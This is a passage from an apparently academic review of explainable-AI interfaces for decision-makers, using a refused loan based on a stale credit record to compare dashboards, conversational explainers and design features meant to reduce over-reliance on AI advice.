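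The result makes a few ready-made what-if answers an attractive alternative to a panel of sliders. Underneath the counterfactual, the loan dashboard could list the risk for debts of £600, £500 and £400, so the officer could see how strongly the recommendation depends on the debts without moving a slider.

### When two techniques give different reasons

A dashboard like IXAII uses two techniques to produce attributions, and they can give different results for the same prediction. This can happen even when both work correctly, because they use different definitions of an input's contribution.

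Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk only when an applicant has both high debts and a missed payment. It adds another 15 points for a recent change of job, regardless of the other inputs. One technique might remove each input in turn and record how far the risk falls. Removing either the debts or the missed payment takes away all 20 points, so each gets 20 and the change of job comes last with 15. SHAP, measured against an applicant with none of these problems, splits the 20 points equally between the debts and the missed payment, so each gets 10 and the change of job comes first. Both charts would be calculated correctly, but an officer who saw them would find different main reasons for the same refusal.

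Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about such disagreements, using a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Each alert came with the three main factors identified by each of two techniques. For one patient, the first technique gave the top rank to the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second did not list it. For another patient, both techniques listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

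The disagreements did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert itself was accurate. They saw the alert as a prompt to examine the patient, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and a senior doctor said that information out of context could make them less certain.

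Clinicians also favoured explanations that matched their own thinking. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one technique because "it fits with my ground truth". Matching a clinician's judgement is a sensible way to choose a useful prompt but a poor test of which technique better describes the model. If the model had relied on something medically irrelevant, the more faithful explanation would have looked less convincing.

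Every alert discussed in the interviews was correct, so the interviews don't show how clinicians respond to conflicting reasons for a false alarm. Ignoring the conflict also has different consequences in lending. A nurse who does so still goes to the bedside and may find the patient well, whereas a loan officer may just refuse the loan. Two conflicting charts could usefully slow the officer down, but agreement between them would not be reassuring, since both techniques would start from the same £700.

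### Reading too much into an explanation

Even when a dashboard shows only one, accurate explanation, users can draw conclusions that the explanation does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 online participants and models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

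One explanation was a bar chart of each input's overall importance to the model. Participants could use it to identify the most important input, but not to decide whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. The correct answer to statements of that kind was "cannot infer".

Participants understood the importance chart and a map of the model's decisions better than they understood counterfactuals or the model's own structure. But they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the chart and the map, and those who did tended to be overconfident. People who find an explanation easy may therefore see less reason to ask what it omits. The participants were lay people. A loan officer may know enough about lending to avoid some of these conclusions, but would still need to learn what a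 SHAP bar means.

The loan dashboard invites similar mistakes.

| View | What it supports | What a user might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for this applicant | The debt ratio raised this prediction by 32 points | The debt figure is correct, or debt matters most for every applicant |
| Counterfactual | Payments of £520 or less would change the recommendation | Debt influenced the prediction more than the missed payment did |
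| What-if control | With £450 entered, the model recommends approval | The applicant will repay the loan |
| Overall importance chart | The model relies heavily on income | A higher income always lowers the risk |

Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly and pairing it with other explanations that fill the gaps. For the attribution, a short caption could be enough, such as "Calculated from the lender's record. The car loan entry is 14 months old." The officer can act on this, so it is more useful than a general warning that explanations have limits.

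### Which errors radiologists could see

Different views expose different kinds of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten radiologists assessed how far lung cancer had spread, using scans that combine anatomy with metabolic activity. Each radiologist staged three patients, first alone, then after seeing a simulated system's recommendation, and again after seeing an explanation. The researchers altered one recommendation for each radiologist to create a disagreement.

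Each patient came with a different explanation. A heatmap marked the areas of the scan behind the recommendation. A concept plot showed broader features the system supposedly used to separate the stages. A decision tree showed the full staging logic.

| View | Errors it helped radiologists see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Missed or wrongly marked lesions | Little insight into why the lesions led to that stage |
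| Concept plot | Concepts that did not match clinical guidelines, such as a crude measure of distance from the main tumour | Hard to interpret |
| Decision tree | Subtle mistakes in classifying the disease | More detail than simple cases needed |

Six radiologists liked heatmaps best, mainly because they were easy to use and fitted the way radiologists already look for lesions. They liked concept plots least. Some of their criticism was misplaced, because when they saw faulty logic in an explanation, they often blamed the explanation rather than the AI. A designer who relied on their ratings might remove the view that had exposed the fault.

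The evidence on errors comes from the radiologists' comments. Baskerville and colleagues did not report how many errors each view helped the radiologists catch. Only one radiologist changed a staging after seeing an explanation, perhaps because the explanations had little influence, or because most radiologists already had the right answer or had made up their minds when they saw the recommendation. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand from a radiologist's reports, so a real model's explanations might be less clear. All ten participants are also listed among the paper's authors, so their favourable ratings are weaker evidence than ratings from independent radiologists would be.

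On the loan dashboard, an attribution could likewise show that the model relied on an odd input, and a decision tree could show a bad threshold. But the radiologists could also compare the heatmap with the scan. To make a similar check, the loan officer would need to see the record behind the debt ratio.

### A default screen for the loan officer

Baskerville and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the depth of an explanation to suit the case. Panigrahi and colleagues add that the default view should be sufficient for a first reading, since some users will never touch the controls. For the loan officer, the default could look like this:

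```
Recommendation: refuse      Risk 70% (refusal starts at 50%)

Figures used
    Income               £2,400    payslip, last month
    Car loan               £250    lender's record, 14 months old
    Personal loan          £300    lender's record, 1 month old
    Credit card            £150    lender's record, 1 month old
    New loan               £500    this application
    Missed payment          Yes    lender's record, 1 month old

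Effect on risk, starting from an average of 30%
    Debt ratio +32    Missed payment +12    Income -4

Existing payments of £520 or less would change the recommendation.

Try a different figure:  [Car loan]  [£250]
```

The screen shows the figures before the attribution because the officer can check them against the file and what the applicant says. It lists each debt separately instead of showing the ratio the model received. It has only one attribution chart, and developers can compare LIME with SHAP in another tab.

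The dashboard also has a single what-if control, which changes one figure at a time and restores the original before the next change. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend this restriction because their participants struggled to separate the effects of several edits made at once. The control should change the entries in the record and recalculate everything that depends on them. If the officer could change the debt ratio directly, the screen might show a ratio of 30% beside debts that still came to 50%. Changing income should also update the debt ratio, because income affects the risk both directly and through that ratio.

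Kölmel and colleagues suggest prompts that steer users towards informative changes. A prompt such as "What if the car loan is paid off?" would set that entry to zero and show the risk falling to 42%. Most models have far more inputs than this one, and a prompt for each would make the useful ones hard to find. The designer could reserve prompts for old entries that could change the recommendation. The attribution identifies candidates, the what-if calculation confirms which would change the result, and the date shows which are worth checking by phone. In this application, only the car loan would qualify.

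## Answering follow-up questions in conversation

With a conversational interface, the loan officer can ask questions and follow-ups instead of searching a dashboard for the right view, but has to know what to ask.

### How a question becomes an answer

Suppose the officer types "Which debts did you count?" The software has to recognise this as a request for the entries behind a figure in the application on the screen. It then chooses a method that can supply them, in this case a search of the lender's record. The search returns three entries with their amounts and dates, and the software puts the result into words.

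With a fixed menu, the designer writes the questions in advance and attaches a method for answering each one. The answers usually come from templates much like those in s(CASP). Because the officer picks from a list, a question cannot be misinterpreted, but the officer is limited to the questions the designer included.

If officers can type freely, a language model can interpret their questions. The designer gives it a list of functions, often called tools, and describes what each one does and which inputs it needs. When an officer asks "What if the car loan has ended?", the language model outputs the name of a function and the inputs, such as the applicant's number and a car loan of £0. Ordinary software runs the function, and the language model writes an answer from the result. It can also use the earlier conversation to work out that "that one" means the car loan. The language model only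 handles questions about the recommendation, which still comes from the lender's statistical model.

### Two conversations about the refused loan

The officer asks why the system recommends refusing the applicant with the out-of-date record. The system lists the debt ratio and a missed payment as the main reasons. When the officer asks which debts were counted, it lists three, with the date of each entry. The officer notices the old date beside the car loan, phones the applicant and learns that the loan ended some time ago. The officer then asks what the risk would be without that loan, and the system gives a figure of 42%, which is low enough for approval.

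A second officer starts with the same question and gets the same answer. The officer then asks what would change the recommendation and learns that existing payments of £520 or less would. The officer also asks how accurate the system is, gets a respectable figure, and refuses the loan. Every answer was correct and relevant, and the officer could reasonably feel they had checked thoroughly, but the car loan never came up.

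Designers often build their lists of questions or functions from the IBM question bank. Its nine types do not cover the question that exposed the error, so designers could easily leave that question out.

### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that later researchers have often used for comparison. TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate a typed question into a command in a small formal language, whose operations include filtering the cases, changing a value, making a prediction and finding a counterfactual. For "What if they were twenty years older?", the command would take the people from the previous question, add 20 to their ages and predict again. TalkToModel then runs the command and fills in a template with the result.

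TalkToModel typically generates 20,000 to 40,000 practice questions with their commands to prepare the translator for a new dataset. It also blocks any output that is not a valid command, but a valid command can still be the wrong one. On test questions that crowd workers had reworded, the best translator produced exactly the right command 63.5% of the time for a credit dataset, 66.4% for one on reoffending and 76.8% for one on diabetes. When a question needed a combination of operations missing from the practice questions, the figures fell to between 24.1% and 51.2%.

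TalkToModel chooses between attribution techniques such as LIME and SHAP. It slightly alters the inputs that each technique ranks highest and keeps the technique whose top inputs change the prediction most. Users therefore don't see conflicting charts, but they also don't learn when the techniques disagree.

Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to answer ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. With TalkToModel, the healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. The median time per question across all participants was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

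Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for a single prediction. To answer them, the workers had to find the right tab and select the right patient. Conversation made this information easier to find, but participants only had to look up facts about the model, so the study does not show whether they would have rejected a wrong diagnosis. One machine learning specialist said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself", and doing so would have helped the second loan officer.

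### Wrong functions, wrong wording and unanswerable questions

*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's translator and templates with a single language model that calls functions, but left the diabetes model and its explanations unchanged. Thirty lay participants used both versions and answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new one and 59.0% with the original. The same explanations were therefore much more useful when the software interpreted users' questions more accurately.

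The new version still made mistakes. In simulated conversations on two subjects, it chose the right function for 92.5% and 96% of questions. In a separate test, its wording matched the function's output in 93.6% and 91.5% of answers. If these errors are independent, about one question in eight would go to the wrong function or get a misreported result. The tests had only 71 questions, and a more capable language model than the small one they used might do better. But users would have trouble spotting any remaining errors, because a misreported result can read as smoothly as a correct one. For example, an answer might include the car loan but leave out the age of the entry.

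Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, prevent this by never showing the functions' results to the language model. The model chooses the functions and describes what it is about to do, and templates display the results. This also keeps patient records away from the company that runs the model.

The language model can still choose the wrong functions or inputs. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests about a heart disease model. The best one chose both correctly in 89.8% of cases and the worst in 72.0%. When a request did not identify the patient, some language models picked patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. A loan officer could similarly get an accurate explanation of another applicant's refusal, so every answer should display the applicant's name.

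Some questions have no answer in the system. The officer might ask whether the applicant has paid off the car loan, which neither the lending model nor the record can settle. A good reply would be that the record shows no repayment, but the entry was last updated 14 months ago. When Barbu and colleagues made requests that none of the functions could meet, the language models responded correctly between 64% and 92% of the time. Some models treated a question about a patient's treatment as a request for data and fetched explanations of the prediction for that patient.

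A user may also ask a sensible question because of a mistaken belief about an earlier explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people about a model that scored credit applications. One participant assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the most important ones. The chatbot gave the right explanation by showing the actual attributions, but it did not point out the misunderstanding, and the participant still held it afterwards.

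The researchers then built a version that first shows users why the explanation on the screen cannot answer their question, then gives one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this version significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study tested how well they understood explanations, but a loan officer needs more than that understanding to reject a bad recommendation.

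### Five ways of presenting loan advice

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, directly measured how much people relied on an AI system's advice in loan decisions. They had 306 participants, recruited online, each judge whether ten applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with the system's advice. The system was wrong about three of the ten. It recommended rejecting two creditworthy applicants, as in the invented loan case.

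One group saw the advice with no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five explanations on separate tabs: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, a what-if control, a decision path and a plot of how one feature affects predictions in general. The other three groups got the same five explanations through conversation. One chose questions from a menu. Another used a menu that steered participants towards the three features they had given as reasons for their first decision. The last could type anything to GPT-4, which called the explanation methods as tools.

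| Group | RSR | RAIR | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Menu-driven conversation | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Menu built around the user's own criteria | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language model | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 minutes |

When participants were right and the system was wrong, those who received only advice kept their own answer more than half the time on average, while those who used the language model did so about one time in nine. This rate (RSR) was significantly lower with each of the four explanation interfaces than with advice alone, and significantly lower with the language model than with the dashboard.

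The interfaces made participants more willing to accept correct advice. The menu-driven conversation had the highest RAIR and was the only interface that differed significantly from advice alone. This result is weaker than the one for RSR, because the overall test for RAIR (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

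Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, despite the large differences in RSR. Every group averaged below 70%, the score participants would have got by accepting every recommendation. The language-model group took almost three times as long as the group that received only advice.

These figures have some weaknesses. Each participant received only three wrong recommendations, so they could contribute at most three cases to RSR. He and colleagues added the language-model group as a follow-up outside their registered plan, so they did not randomly assign participants between it and the other four groups. The participants were not lending experts, who might defend a correct first decision more firmly.

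He and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings of understanding or in trust between the dashboard and the two menu-driven conversations. Their abstract nevertheless reports that conversation gave users a better understanding of the system and more trust in it than the dashboard did, although their own test did not support the claim about understanding.

The study also used an objective measure, which compared the three features each participant named as most important to the decision with SHAP's ranking of the features by their influence on the system. The language-model group scored significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations. But this measure partly captures agreement with the system, so a participant who understood its reasons and rejected them could get a low score.

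### The illusion of understanding

He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In their view, plausible explanations made participants feel that they understood the system, so they gave up correct answers too easily. The researchers argue that GPT-4's fluent replies made the illusion stronger.

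Some of the data fit this account. Participants who gave higher ratings for their understanding of the features, or for the usefulness of the explanations, tended to have a lower RSR, with correlations of about −0.3. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) provides similar evidence that fluent text makes people feel better informed. Adding text written by a language model to explanation charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26.

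But an illusion is a gap between how much people think they understand and how much they do, and He and colleagues did not measure that gap well. They could have asked participants to rate their understanding, predict the system's decision on new applications and then rate themselves again. Their objective measure had almost the same correlation with RSR (−0.297) as the self-ratings, so people who scored well on it also tended to give up correct answers.

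The account explains the language-model group's results especially poorly. This group had the lowest RSR, but its trust scores tended to be lower than those of the other groups with explanations, though not significantly. It also did not rate the explanations significantly higher. If GPT-4 had created a stronger illusion, the group's trust scores or explanation ratings should probably have been higher.

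The result could have other causes. Participants may have got tired after an hour on a task that the researchers had expected to take 30 minutes. Some also asked GPT-4 whether the applicant was creditworthy, and may have treated its answer as a second opinion if it repeated the system's verdict. People with explanations abandoned more correct answers, but the experiment cannot show which of these causes was responsible.

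### The case for dialogue

People usually explain things to one another by talking. Researchers who build conversational systems often cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, which describes explanation as a social exchange. The explainer chooses what to say based on what the listener seems to know, and the listener asks about anything still unclear. A static page cannot adjust this way, so dialogue should help people learn how a model works.

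There is some evidence that people understand a model better when they can ask follow-up questions in conversation. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, gave lay participants explanations of a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One group picked questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window, while the other saw all the answers at once in a static report. The chat group became significantly better at predicting the model's decisions, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood it. Participants who improved most asked more questions, especially about individual features.

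The report contained all the answers available in the chat, so the chat group had no extra information. But Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, participants who justified their final answers with an attribute that was irrelevant to the model. A clearer interface might have prevented that mistake, so these exclusions could have distorted the comparison. The task also rewarded participants for predicting the model's decision, whether or not it was right.

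*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation helps people find a model's faults. The researchers gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model of bike rentals, whose charts showed oddities such as higher demand in strong winds. Some participants could question a language model about the charts, while the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Both groups later predicted rentals more accurately than the model did. The conversation group identified 34% of the model's weak regions and the other group 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and a study this small could miss a moderate benefit.

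Conversation does not necessarily make an AI decision more acceptable to the public. In *From Explaining to Engaging*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2025) surveyed 562 people about an imagined AI decision in child welfare. Some saw a static explanation, some could reorder the factors behind the decision, and some had a question-and-answer session. Interactivity did not significantly affect how fair they thought the decision was or whether they were willing to see such a system adopted. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more. The survey measured citizens' opinions, not whether a caseworker would catch a wrong decision.

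A human colleague who knew that the car loan entry was 14 months old would probably mention it when the officer asked why the system recommended refusal. The software described here mostly provides such information only when the user asks the right question. Conversation is therefore a good way to find an explanation the user already wants, but He and colleagues' results give a lender reason to be wary of using it to improve reliance.

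A lender who uses it anyway could have the system mention old entries in its answer to "Why refuse?" and include "Which debts did you count?" among the suggested questions. Officers would probably use the suggestion. In the language-model group of He and colleagues' study, participants could type anything, but about 40% of their 1,946 queries were based on the five questions the interface suggested.

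## Getting users to check a conclusion before accepting it

Phoning the applicant would reveal that the record is out of date, whichever kind of explanation the loan officer sees. But an officer who has just read a sensible reason for refusal has little incentive to call. An interface can make checking quicker, or it can get the officer to think about the application before the system's reasons persuade them.

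### Why reasons make wrong conclusions easier to accept

In early experiments, explanations improved people's decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the two together, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) removed that possibility by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Across three datasets, people did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

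Explanations written by language models can also make people rely more on an AI when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on the AI more when they saw such explanations, but their accuracy barely changed, and much of the added reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs repeating, but it is consistent with *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where written explanations did not help people override wrong advice.

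One reason users don't check a conclusion is that they hardly read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered this by accident while comparing ways of presenting explanations. They analysed data from 283 online participants, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants decided alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Most participants also saw which features had influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

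In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the incorrect answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. This result probably understates how much people read, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants generally took about half as long over the final decision when the AI agreed with them. The loan officer who gets 50% from the same out-of-date record also agrees with the system, and will probably pay the least attention to the explanation when both are wrong.

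Getting people to spend longer on a decision did not stop them from accepting wrong answers. With a bar chart or text explanation, participants spent three to four times as long on the final decision as with no explanation, and were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Across all formats, they switched in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Participants with no prior experience of AI who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, roughly what participants would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

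### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

People also accept wrong conclusions because many explanations give them nothing to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. The paper's standard for a helpful explanation is complementary performance, where the person and AI together do better than either alone.

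In their clearest example, a person has to say whether any path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit, which may take a long search. If the AI answers yes and marks a path, the person can trace it in seconds. If the marked path crosses a wall, the person knows not to rely on it, but still has to search the maze without help, because a faulty path does not prove that the maze has no valid one. Because a marked path is quick to check, an AI that is less accurate than the person can still be useful.

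Highlighting the evidence for an AI's conclusion helps users check it when the highlighted text is enough to settle the question. If the question is where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the user can confirm the answer at once. Highlighting helps less when the conclusion depends on the whole text. Suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To check the classification, the user has to read the whole review, as they would have done without the AI.

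Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In five it did, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone, which is called complementary performance. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification and performance was not complementary. The remaining three showed complementary performance, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Predicting the results of new experiments would be a harder test.

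An explanation can also expose an error by revealing a bad reason, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely. An AI often reaches a wrong answer for a plausible reason. Rejecting every answer that has a bad reason would also introduce new mistakes, because some of those answers can be right. And a user who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem from scratch.

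The claims behind the loan refusal differ in how easily the officer can verify them. The officer can check the arithmetic using only what is on the screen, but has to look outside the system to find out whether the car loan is still open. Nobody can verify in advance that an applicant will default, because two applicants with identical files may behave differently. An explanation interface helps most with claims like the one about the car loan, where the answer exists and the screen can show the officer where to find it.

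Fok and Weld use two identical loan applications to criticise measures that count reliance as appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. They would rather ask whether the user relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the person or the AI, given what was known. Their objection is fair when the outcome depends partly on luck, but it does not excuse a user who missed the paid-off loan, since a phone call before the decision would have revealed it.

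### When a check is worth the time

Even when users can check an AI's answer, doing so may take too long. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people engage with an explanation when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort, and otherwise accept the AI's answer. Their maze study is one of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table.

Suppose the loan system is wrong about 10% of applications, a check catches 80% of those errors, and each uncaught mistake costs 50 minutes to put right. The average time saved by a check is

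$$0.10 \times 0.80 \times 50 = 4 \text{ minutes}.$$

Checking saves time only if it takes less than four minutes. If phoning the applicant takes six minutes, an officer who phones about every application loses time overall, so it is sensible never to phone.

The calculation changes if the officer can see which applications are more likely to contain an error. Suppose a fifth of them include an entry that is more than a year old, and these have a higher error rate:

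| Applications | Share of total | Error rate | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an entry over a year old | 20% | 30% | 12 minutes |
| With recent entries only | 80% | 5% | 2 minutes |
| All | 100% | 10% | 4 minutes |

The six-minute call is now worthwhile for the first group but not the second. Showing the date beside each debt therefore helps, even though the date alone doesn't verify anything. An attribution chart takes time to read, so it makes checking less worthwhile unless it helps the officer find errors.

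Officers decide whether to check based on the error rate they believe, which may be too low. An officer who thinks the system is wrong only 2% of the time will see no point in a check that takes longer than 48 seconds. The limit is also 48 seconds at the true error rate if the officer loses only 10 of the 50 minutes and the applicant or a colleague loses the rest. In that case a better explanation may not be enough, and the lender would have to give officers time for checks or make them bear more of the consequences of mistakes. The calculation also leaves out the harm when a check leads someone to reject a correct conclusion.

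### Asking for an answer first, adding a delay and hiding the advice

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a user's quick, intuitive judgement to encourage more careful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in 2021. One required users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, one delayed the AI's answer, and one showed it only on request. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

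Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's gives them something to compare with the recommendation. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, which could mean they judged better or were just more stubborn. But in Green and Chen's 2019 study, answering first improved the joint performance of person and AI.

Having users answer before they see the AI's conclusion does not reliably stop them from accepting a wrong one. Everyone in the loan study by He and colleagues answered first, yet participants who used the language model still gave up most of their correct answers when the system was wrong. Answering first can also make people defend a mistake. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it.

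Answering first would not help in the loan case either, because the officer and the system use the same record. It would be more useful to ask the officer for information that isn't in the record. Before showing its recommendation, the interface could list the three debts and have the officer mark the ones they have confirmed are still open. This takes longer than clicking "approve" or "refuse", so the lender might include this step only when an entry is old.

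A delay gives people time to think without adding information. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested two ten-second delays with people answering science questions. Only participants who had just reported high trust in the AI had to pause after its advice appeared. This pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Participants with low trust instead saw the message "AI is thinking" before the advice. The message did not reduce inappropriate reliance or improve accuracy, and it was misleading because the AI was not doing any extra reasoning. A pause probably works best when people already have the information they need to check the advice. For example, an officer who sees only a £700 total won't find out about the car loan by waiting ten seconds.

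Making people think harder can also fail to improve their decisions. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 203 cases. The researchers compared six kinds of support, with 18 people in each group. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but having the AI ask questions to prompt reflection did not, nor did asking participants to rate their own confidence. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the AI's questions. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from text explanations, but its detailed results report one from visual explanations instead.

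### Effort that people will not make

Showing advice or explanations only on request seems to conflict with an older finding. In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed research mainly on systems built from expert knowledge and concluded that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommended making explanations specific to the case, and either showing them automatically where this would not be intrusive or putting them behind links.

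Gregor and Benbasat found that explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need specific knowledge for the task. The officer with the out-of-date record may be in none of these situations, because nothing looks wrong and the sum is familiar. If the dates of the debts are behind a button marked "Explain", the officer will probably never click it.

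The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different risks. Buçinca and colleagues wanted to stop people from accepting advice too quickly, while Gregor and Benbasat wanted people to benefit from explanations. A designer can meet both aims by choosing carefully what users must click to see. The debts and their dates can stay in view, as on the dashboard's default screen, while the recommendation and the argument for it stay hidden until the officer has looked at the debts. None of these researchers tested that arrangement, so a lender should compare it with an ordinary screen before adopting it.

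Gregor and Benbasat also expected explanations that follow Toulmin's model of argument to be more persuasive and to increase trust and acceptance. They presented this as an advantage, which it is when the system is right. But a persuasive explanation can also lead users to accept a wrong conclusion, which is a reason to include the rebuttal, the part of Toulmin's model that states when the conclusion would not hold.

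### Partial explanations and evidence for both sides

A partial explanation leaves the user some of the work. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which the AI marks 90% of the path and the person has to find the rest. They think this would still save enough effort to improve decisions. In a second imagined maze, the person has to decide which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. Marking only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because the person would still have to work out the other two. Marking the shortest path to each exit would make the comparison easy. Both ideas are untested conjectures.

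The three-exit maze shows why an argument for one option can be hard to check even when every step is sound. Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI" deals with this by dropping the recommendation. The user considers a hypothesis, the system supplies evidence for and against it, and the user decides. On the loan officer's screen, it might look like this:

```
You are considering: refuse

Evidence for
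    Repayments are 50% of income
    The applicant missed a payment in the past year

Evidence against
    The car loan entry is 14 months old
    Without the car loan, repayments are 39.6% of income
```

The officer now sees the objection without having to think of it. But this works only if the designer has already decided that an old entry counts as evidence against a refusal. Otherwise the list would leave out the car loan, as an attack tree would.

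Evidence on this approach is limited. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Ma and colleagues that compared recommendations, a balanced list of evidence, and arguments against the user's own choice. Each had advantages and disadvantages, and the task was simple text classification. The paper also describes a study with pilots, who had to combine information from several sources. Support throughout that process led to less over-reliance than a recommendation did, and the pilots accepted it better. Combining this support with recommendations produced faster decisions.

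Results from Palod and colleagues' exam experiment also favoured showing both sides, but the arguments shown were about the AI's answer. The experiment did not test what happens when people start with their own hypothesis.

### Feedback on the user's own reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues tested another alternative to recommendations by building two language-model assistants for a simulated investment platform with 31 funds. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold. The 21 participants tried both assistants, in random order, while managing a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor.

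| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Mental effort score (higher is more demanding) | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Felt confident before seeing how the portfolio performed | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing how it performed | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

Participants spent most of the extra time writing, which took more than eight minutes on average. Some participants found the comments easier to evaluate because they had already thought through the problem. One had planned to choose a single biotechnology fund, and ExtendAI pointed out that the two funds they were considering had different focuses.

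ExtendAI also reassured people, perhaps without good reason. One participant said, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy." Others said it gave them few new ideas, while RecommendAI was more likely to suggest something they had not considered. In the loan case, an officer might write, "Refuse, because repayments are 50% of income." A language model working from the same record could reply that the calculation is correct, which would leave the officer more confident in the wrong decision. To be useful, the model would have to look for the assumptions behind the figure and point out that it includes a car loan nobody has confirmed for 14 months.

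The experiment does not show that ExtendAI led to better decisions. Participants added an average of three countries to their portfolios after using ExtendAI and 2.3 after using RecommendAI, but RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading investments across industries. Individual results varied widely, and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance. They also did not include any deliberately wrong advice for participants to catch. Seventeen minutes might be reasonable for a large business loan, but a lender could hardly require that for every personal loan.

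### Changing the explanation to suit the user's trust

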